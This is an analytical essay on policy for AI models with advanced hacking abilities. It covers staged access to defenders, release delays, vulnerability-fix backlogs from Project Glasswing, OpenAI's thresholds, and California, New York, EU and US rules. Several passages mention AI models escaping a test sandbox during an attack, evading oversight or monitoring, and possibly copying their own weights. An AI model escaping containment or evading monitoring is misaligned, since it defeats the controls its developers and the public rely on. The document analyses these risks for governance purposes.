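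Defenders have a large advantage over attackers because they can change the software. Once a maintainer fixes a flaw and users install the update, no attacker can use it against them again. But fixing takes time. Suppose an attacker needs one week to find a flaw and exploit it, while a maintainer needs eight weeks to find it, fix it and get most users to update. If both get the model on the same day, users are exposed for seven weeks. Giving the maintainer the model seven weeks earlier would prevent that exposure for most users.

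This is a good argument for giving defenders the model before everyone else, because they have no head start if everyone gets it at once. It therefore supports holding back general release for a while, provided that defenders have access in the meantime.

The complaint that filters also block defenders is harder to answer. Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of requests for advanced security work, such as chaining several exploits together. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* reports that the public version of Astra will review and patch code but won't write demonstration exploits, which defenders often need to prove that a flaw is real or that a fix works. In July, safeguards on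 commercial models blocked Hugging Face's first attempts to analyse the attack on its own servers.

OpenAI accepts that its limits on Astra have this drawback. Its researcher Fouad Matin replied, in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that without safeguards the same abilities "could also make attackers more effective". Both points are true, and a filter that checks only the request can do little to block attackers without also blocking defenders, because both may ask for the same exploit.

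On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that the company did not have safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release, and knew of no other developer that did. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model, with filters that were less precise in some cases. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model, and that Anthropic expected some legitimate security work to be redirected too.

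### Rivals a few months behind

Another argument is that holding a model back achieves little if a competitor will soon release one just as capable. Anthropic gave its first partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. By early June, about two months later, OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.5, which had matched Mythos Preview in British government tests.

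Open-weight models, which anyone can download, strengthen the argument. Users can remove the refusals from their own copies, and the developer can't withdraw a copy or close an account. Once an open-weight model is as good at hacking as Astra, a criminal no longer needs Astra, and Astra's filters mainly inconvenience defenders.

The arrival of equally capable open-weight models limits how long a delay is useful, but a short delay can still help. If such a model will appear in six months, holding a model back for nine months gives six months of protection, followed by three months in which the drawbacks of delay continue with little benefit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the purpose of early access as giving defenders time before similar models become generally available or reach malicious users.

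Competition is a much weaker argument against safeguards during development than against holding models back from release. A rival's careless training does not make OpenAI's own models less likely to break out of a test environment.

### The marginal risk clause

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival develops or releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival, sharing information to support that claim.

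The reasoning is that "marginal" risk, the risk OpenAI adds to what already exists, shrinks when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI would then inconvenience its customers for little benefit.

One criticism of OpenAI's clause is that it lets the least careful company set the standard for the rest. Suppose the safeguards at three companies stop 95, 90 and 80 per cent of attempted misuse, and a fourth company releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40 per cent. If the first three all had this clause, each could weaken its safeguards to 45 per cent and still be more protective than the fourth, as long as it judged that the overall risk had hardly changed. If the fourth company then dropped to 20 per cent, the others could weaken theirs again.

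OpenAI requires itself to stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". This helps, because a company using the clause could not fall below the rival it was responding to, and would have to improve again if that rival did. But the requirement sets no fixed minimum. One that applied whatever competitors did, such as stopping at least 80 per cent of attempted misuse, would deal with the problem better.

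OpenAI could also avoid the duty to announce a change. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI could take a careless rival into account in that judgment, without using the clause or announcing anything.

As written, the clause covers safeguards during development as well as at release. But it would be hard to use it to relax safeguards during development, because a rival's public model doesn't reduce the harm that one of OpenAI's own models could do by escaping from a test. Relaxing containment would therefore probably increase the overall risk, which the clause doesn't allow.

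### Staged access

The main compromise is staged access, in which a developer gives a capability first to users it has vetted and widens access later. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, and also sell a more restricted version of the same model to the public.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with looser safeguards, for work such as finding flaws, analysing malicious software and checking fixes. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specifically for security work, including building exploits. When OpenAI announced its safeguards for Astra, it said a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cyber abilities first, followed by Daybreak Blue users.

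The difference between the tiers can be very large. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that run alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the refusals OpenAI trained into the model. With Blue access, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2 per cent of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, barely more than the public version. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model available through Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent.

OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors what they do and requires them to declare that their work is authorised. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes their account harder to take over. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, Daybreak has reached 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, and OpenAI has offered defenders $1 billion in credits.

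Anthropic began with a much smaller group when it launched Project Glasswing in April with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 organisations initially had access to Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, each of which had to meet its security requirements.

In October, Anthropic brought Mythos into its Cyber Verification Program, which people can apply to join. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

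| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Building exploits and carrying out authorised test attacks | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | None |

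An individual needs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access must confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic reviews each Specialized Access application with the US government. All tiers prohibit uses including extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

Vetting reduces the conflict between safety and usefulness because the developer knows who is asking as well as what they are asking for. But it works only for people who apply before they need it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four days. A company that applied for Defense Access when it discovered such an attack might wait two days for an answer, and Red Team Access would come far too late.

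Anthropic's second method avoids much of the vetting by putting Mythos inside a product that returns only certain results, such as a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Customers of Claude Security can have Mythos 5 scan their own code, but they can't talk to the model or ask it for an exploit. This seems to be a good way to give ordinary companies most of the benefit. It isn't completely safe, because an attacker might submit somebody else's open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse, and a description of a flaw would help them write an exploit.

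### Who chooses the defenders?

Staged access gives the developer a great deal of power. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. The same companies make money from that access. A security firm that can't get the strongest models may lose customers to one that can, even if its staff are just as good.

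OpenAI has expressed a similar worry. CyberScoop quotes it as saying that it isn't practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wants to rely on verification and accountability instead. That approach is better than choosing partners privately, but somebody still has to write and apply the criteria.

Anthropic's published criteria for Red Team Access favour established firms, although they are a reasonable way to keep out criminals, who could easily register a new company. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply only if it has existed for at least a year, employs two testers with certificates in offensive security and provides evidence of recent work. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access at all. A power company outside the United States might also be uneasy about needing a review that involves the US government.

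Both companies could reduce the problem without a general release by letting an outside body hear appeals and publishing how many applicants they reject.

Secrecy before release is a bigger concern, because the developer and anyone it chooses can use a capability that nobody else has, perhaps without the public knowing it exists. Releasing the model would end that advantage, but the developer would soon have a better model in training. Outside scrutiny during development is a more lasting remedy and is itself a safeguard, so people who worry about concentrated power and people who worry about unreleased models want much the same thing here.

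### Has a head start helped?

Staged access has produced a huge number of reports of flaws, but defenders benefit only if somebody fixes them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said in May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. By October, the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

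Outsiders can follow that process only for open-source software, where Anthropic publishes running totals. The November figures below come from Anthropic (2026). The May figures for reports and patches come from an archived post on the security site Openwall (2026) that quotes the same Anthropic page. The May count of candidate flaws comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws.

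| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 | +638 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +23 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +126 |

In an average week, Claude models found 638 possible flaws, maintainers received reports of 149 and they released fixes for 23. If Anthropic sent no more reports, maintainers working at that rate would need

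4,458 ÷ 22.7 ≈ 196 weeks,

or nearly four years, to clear the backlog. To stop it growing at the present rate of reporting, they would have to work between six and seven times as fast.

The flaws in the backlog were there before Claude found them, so a growing backlog doesn't mean that the software is becoming less safe. The danger increases when attackers can find the flaws too. The benefit of a head start is therefore the number of flaws that maintainers fix before that happens, which at this rate is about 300 in three months. If they could work four times as fast, they would fix as many in three months as they now do in a year. Paying for more people to check and fix flaws may help defenders more than a longer delay.

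Checking flaws and fixing them are both bottlenecks. Anthropic says that human checking limits how many flaws it can report, and by November outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. Maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, then have to assess each report and write a fix. Anthropic has started sending some projects unchecked reports, often at their request. This gets information to maintainers sooner but gives them more work. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and still had nine to assess.

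Some of the reports also exaggerate the severity of the flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of these flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. If maintainers can't trust the ratings, they will find it harder to decide which flaws to fix first.

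AI could help to write the fixes, but it wasn't reliable at this in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complicated flaws. Few of the patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without changing how the program behaved. The test was small and used only difficult flaws, and newer models may do better. Still, a bad patch can be worse than none if it persuades a maintainer that the flaw is fixed.

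#### Fixed, patched or invisible

The commonly cited count of 217 fixed flaws understates Glasswing's results. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeats this count from VulnCheck. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, whereas maintainers had released patches for 629 flaws. The larger number better reflects what maintainers have done, although it doesn't show how many users have installed the patches.

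Neither figure includes what Glasswing's partners have fixed in their own products. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in Windows, the fix does not appear in Anthropic's ledger. Public records of flaws, known as CVEs, show some sign of this work. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found that notable organisations published about 1,300 high- or critical-severity records in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Companies often publish such a record when they release a fix, so they had probably repaired many of these flaws.

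In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier objects that Anthropic asks people to trust its claims without releasing the details. Some secrecy is necessary, because a list of thousands of unfixed flaws would greatly help attackers. Anthropic partly addresses the objection by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. By November, this covered 7,349 of the 37,966 candidates. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint. A match proves that Anthropic had the finding when it published the fingerprint, but not that the flaw was serious.

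#### What attackers have done

Attackers have so far used few of the flaws that Anthropic found. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November and credited 442 to Anthropic. It knew of attacks using two of the 442, or 0.45 per cent.

VulnCheck presents the low number, two out of 442, as evidence against Anthropic's warnings. But a successful head start would also produce a low number, since its aim is to fix flaws before attackers can use them. Two cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws.

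The number of attacks can also grow while the share of flaws exploited stays low. If attackers exploited 1 per cent of recorded flaws in each of two successive years, and the number of recorded flaws doubled from the first year to the second, the number of exploited flaws would also double.

In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The evidence seems to support this. Early access has clearly helped defenders find flaws, and has led to at least several hundred fixes in open-source software and probably many more elsewhere. We do not yet know whether it has prevented serious attacks.

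### Objections to safeguards during development

A developer that contains a model during development, by securing its weights and monitoring it, can still use the model to help defenders. Before OpenAI offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to customers, its researchers used the model to find two unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and reported them to Google. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws before it announced Glasswing.

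Safeguards during development can still delay release indirectly. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. If defenders got Astra two weeks later as a result, that would mean about 45 fewer patches at the rate in the table, although Astra might have led to more or fewer than Anthropic's models did. This loss is small compared with the risk of another break-in by a more capable model.

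The objection that applies most directly to development is that attaching heavy duties to a threshold gives a developer a reason not to find that its model has reached it. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model already needs safeguards before release, and the main additional consequence of a Critical rating is interference with development. The temptation to avoid such a finding is therefore greatest at the Critical threshold.

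Suppose, using invented numbers, that declaring a model Critical would cost its developer $300 million in delays. If the developer wrongly denies that the model is Critical, there is a 10 per cent chance that outsiders will find out, which would cost the company $2 billion in lost business and penalties. The expected cost of denial is $200 million, less than the cost of the delays. If outside testing raised the chance of discovery to 20 per cent, that expected cost would rise to $400 million, and the developer would save money by being honest.

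The developer could avoid a Critical finding without lying, by stopping a test after one day instead of two, giving the model weaker tools or deciding that "many" hardened systems means more than it has tested. OpenAI's framework leaves room for this because the final finding depends on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence as well as on test scores.

GPT-5.6-Cyber shows how difficult such cases are to judge from outside. On 10 August, three days after saying that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6-Cyber was High but not Critical. OpenAI also reported in that post that the model had helped find at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical flaws in a popular database and, in an operating system kernel, more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater control of the computer. That list sounds close to "many hardened real-world critical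 systems".

There may be a good explanation for the rating. The threshold requires a model to produce working exploits without human intervention, and OpenAI didn't claim that the model had turned most of these flaws into exploits or worked without guidance. It also said that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol only at some specialised tasks. But OpenAI hadn't published the full evaluations when it announced the rating, so readers couldn't check the most important part of the judgement.

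Astra is counterevidence, since OpenAI declared it Critical even though this disrupted its work. But one honest finding doesn't remove the incentive to avoid such a declaration, and the next decision may come when a competitor is further ahead or a delay would cost more.

Abolishing the duties would remove the temptation to deny that a model is Critical, but it would also remove the protection. A better solution is for developers to introduce most of the isolation and monitoring gradually as models approach the threshold, so that crossing it adds less cost. In the example, if half of the $300 million were already necessary at the High tier, declaring the model Critical would cost another $150 million, and denial would no longer pay even at the lower chance of discovery. The disadvantage is that some models would have expensive safeguards without ever becoming dangerous enough to need them.

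## What does the law require before release?

Developers are more likely to admit that a model is Critical if a regulator would otherwise find out and punish them. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now make this somewhat more likely, but their strictest duties mostly begin at release. Before then, large developers mainly have to follow a published safety framework, protect their models from theft and report some risks and incidents. The United States has no general federal law on dangerous models, and its government has relied on voluntary agreements and one forceful use of export controls.

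### How much harm counts?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk can come from developing or storing a model as well as from releasing it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition, while the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives no figures.

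| | People harmed | Damage | Which cyberattacks count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Any that could do this much harm |
| California and New York | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or while evading control |
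| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model enables |

An AI attack as costly as NotPetya would pass the states' threshold but not OpenAI's.

The state laws are also narrower because they count expert-level help from a model only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a criminal had a model write an exploit and then ran the attack personally, the damage could exceed $1 billion without meeting the definition of catastrophic risk. Assistant, the hypothetical model that points out flaws to human experts, would therefore probably fall outside the definition. The EU's definition seems better here because it includes making attacks much easier for malicious people.

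All three laws cover models based on the computing power used to train them. The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". If a company trained Generalist, the invented model that breaks into dozens of hardened systems, with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, most of the state rules would not apply to it. The EU's threshold, by contrast, may cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected its duties to apply to between 5 and 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold.

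### California and New York

California places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Each must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets its thresholds, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal use. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". The state doesn't set the thresholds or choose the safeguards, so a company could comply by writing a lenient framework and following it.

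A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model, which in this law means making it available to outsiders. Giving it to a testing firm doesn't count as deployment. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

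Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company might not have to report the theft of Astra's weights until someone had been hurt or killed.

The Hugging Face attack would be a borderline case, even assuming that the models involved were large enough for the law to cover. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The attack could count only if the models had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The law exempts tests designed to elicit such deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exemption might not apply. OpenAI could argue that breaking out of a sandbox isn't deception.

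Whistleblowers may be the state's best chance of learning about a concealed finding. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and the law forbids the company to retaliate. The late amendments removed this protection for contractors, which could matter because developers hire outside firms to run some of their most dangerous tests.

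New York's original bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. This prohibition would have applied only at release. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports, and negotiated a replacement without the prohibition. She signed the replacement in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

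The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) mostly copies California's law. It is stricter about incidents, requiring developers to report one within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. Companies also need the state's agreement to summarize internal risks on a schedule other than quarterly, and a new state office can write further reporting rules.

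New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model in the state. The statement lists only the company's owners, addresses and contacts, with no information about what the model can do. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding information, getting access to models or ordering recalls, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. Companies that don't sign it must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

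The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers a model's whole life, including development before release. Companies must run light tests at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training, but they don't have to complete a full risk assessment until just before release.

Measure 4.2, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains the most important duty for an unreleased model. Signatories will "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they determine that its risks are acceptable. If they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before going further. This is the closest of these rules to OpenAI's halt clause, and it is better in some respects because it clearly covers internal use and requires a safety margin in case the tests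 underestimate the model or the safeguards fail.

Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which is a weakness in the rules. The Code limits this freedom somewhat by requiring companies to define measurable tiers for cyber offence, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and to justify why staying within their criteria keeps the risk acceptable. The Commission can challenge a poor justification, but it has no official figure to compare it with.

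The Code is more specific about theft. Throughout a model's life, its developer must protect it against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million to spend. The developer must also guard against insiders, which the Code defines to include AI models, so it has to consider that a model might copy its own weights. These duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

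Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was hurt. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack, so a report would have been due by 25 July. The Code may not cover the research prototype behind most of the attack, because the AI Act's duties apply to companies that put models on the EU market and OpenAI never planned to release this one. It more clearly covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, because OpenAI did release that model.

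The EU can also impose much larger penalties than the states. Under the AI Act, it can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

### OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the companion document from May 2026, is the company's official framework under California's law. It is also the public summary of the framework OpenAI needs under the EU Code. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

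OpenAI applies the risk assessments and safeguards in the newer document mostly to released models. It extends them to internal use only in some cases, and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. If staff were using an unreleased Critical model, the document might cover the danger that it would evade monitoring, but apparently not the danger that an employee would use it to attack someone. A separate security section covers the theft of unreleased weights.

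This seems narrower than what California requires. The state's law calls for companies to address catastrophic risk from internal use in general and mentions evading oversight as one example, but OpenAI covers only that example. It may have a good reason, since California's definition of catastrophic risk already leaves out most attacks that people direct themselves. But a model could also cause a catastrophe during internal use without evading oversight, for instance if nobody was monitoring it.

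OpenAI's document also falls short of Measure 4.2. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model until it has better safeguards, but doesn't clearly promise to stop developing it. The public document is only a summary, so the full version that goes to the EU may be stricter.

### What Washington requested and what it compelled

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to create a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and deciding which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The order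 expressly avoids creating a mandatory licence. In early August, the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework but declined to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026).

On 12 June, only ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the models didn't return until 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in October. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic presumably withdrew the models from everyone because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign.

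OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer the model only to a limited group that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the administration pressured it to do so. Formally, the government only requested the limit, but it did so while Anthropic's models were still off the market.

| Date (2026) | Measure | Voluntary or compelled? |
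|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Early government access to models with advanced cyber abilities | Voluntary |
| 12 June | Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Compelled |
| 26 June | Restricted first release of GPT-5.6 | A request, under pressure |
| 29 September | White House accord on safety teams, auditors and internal controls | Voluntary |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary programme had become a compulsory approval system. Just Security points out that the president couldn't lawfully create such a system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Both can be right, because the government may lack the power to require approval from every developer but can still use export controls against one company, and other developers will notice.

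This kind of pressure is a poor substitute for a rule, because developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". The pressure also came at or after release, when Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained and tested the models. Export controls could in principle apply earlier, because US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export.

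The September agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, may have more effect on development. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If these standards cover training and internal use, the auditors could check safeguards that the state laws leave almost entirely to the companies. But the law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments, so a company that missed a deadline would not break a law.

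### Must a developer report an unreleased model?

None of these laws clearly requires a developer to tell anyone promptly that an unreleased model has crossed a capability threshold. Suppose a company in California sends the state its quarterly summary on 31 December and discovers on 5 January that its unreleased model, Generalist, is Critical. Staff start using the model in February. The company must include any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use in its next summary, on 31 March, nearly three months after the discovery. If the company releases the model on 5 April, the state will have had five days' notice and the public will have had none.

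The EU might find out earlier, but only indirectly. According to BCLP, companies must without delay notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, when they have a model with systemic risk. But computing power alone can trigger this duty, so the notice needn't mention hacking. Each company must also keep an up-to-date estimate in its framework of when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now. A developer that discovered Generalist's abilities should arguably revise this estimate, and would then have five business days after approving the revision to send it to the AI Office.

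The detailed report on Generalist would not be due until its release. The AI Office can allow another 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and provides an interim report.

OpenAI therefore probably had no legal duty to announce in August that Astra might be Critical, so a less candid company could have kept quiet. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient, and wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and more visibility into internal deployment. Lawmakers could also require developers to notify a regulator confidentially within 72 hours of finding that a model has crossed a threshold, or that they can't rule this out. This would add little work, because the developer would already have done the assessment. But it would also give developers another reason to avoid such a finding, so it would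 work best alongside outside testing.

### Can a regulator enforce a company's own threshold?

California's attorney general can sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" for up to $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general will be able to do the same from January, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These laws can therefore turn a company's voluntary promises into legal obligations, which is probably the most important thing they do for safety before release.

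It is less clear that this applies to OpenAI's halt clause, which is in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has named a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its official framework in California. The attorney general could argue that both documents qualify, because the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk and OpenAI says the two together describe its practices. OpenAI could answer that it deliberately put its legal commitments in one document and its more ambitious ones in the other. The attorney general might do better to argue that OpenAI made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The law also prohibits such statements, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

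A company can also change its framework, and both state laws give it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical 27 days before releasing it. A developer on the same schedule could weaken its framework on the day it first suspected that a model was Critical, then release the model before it had to publish the change.

The state penalties are also small compared with the cost of delay. In the earlier example, declaring a model Critical cost its developer $300 million, which is 300 times a $1 million penalty. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, however, and might force the company to hand over internal records. The EU's fines are large enough to affect a developer's decision, at least for companies that sell their models there.

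Enforcement may even encourage vaguer promises. A violation is much harder to prove if a company promised only to keep risk "within acceptable levels" than if it promised to stop development when a model can break into ten hardened products. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring companies to set thresholds specific enough to test. The EU Code does this for cyber offence by requiring measurable tiers, but California and New York let companies decide how precise to be.
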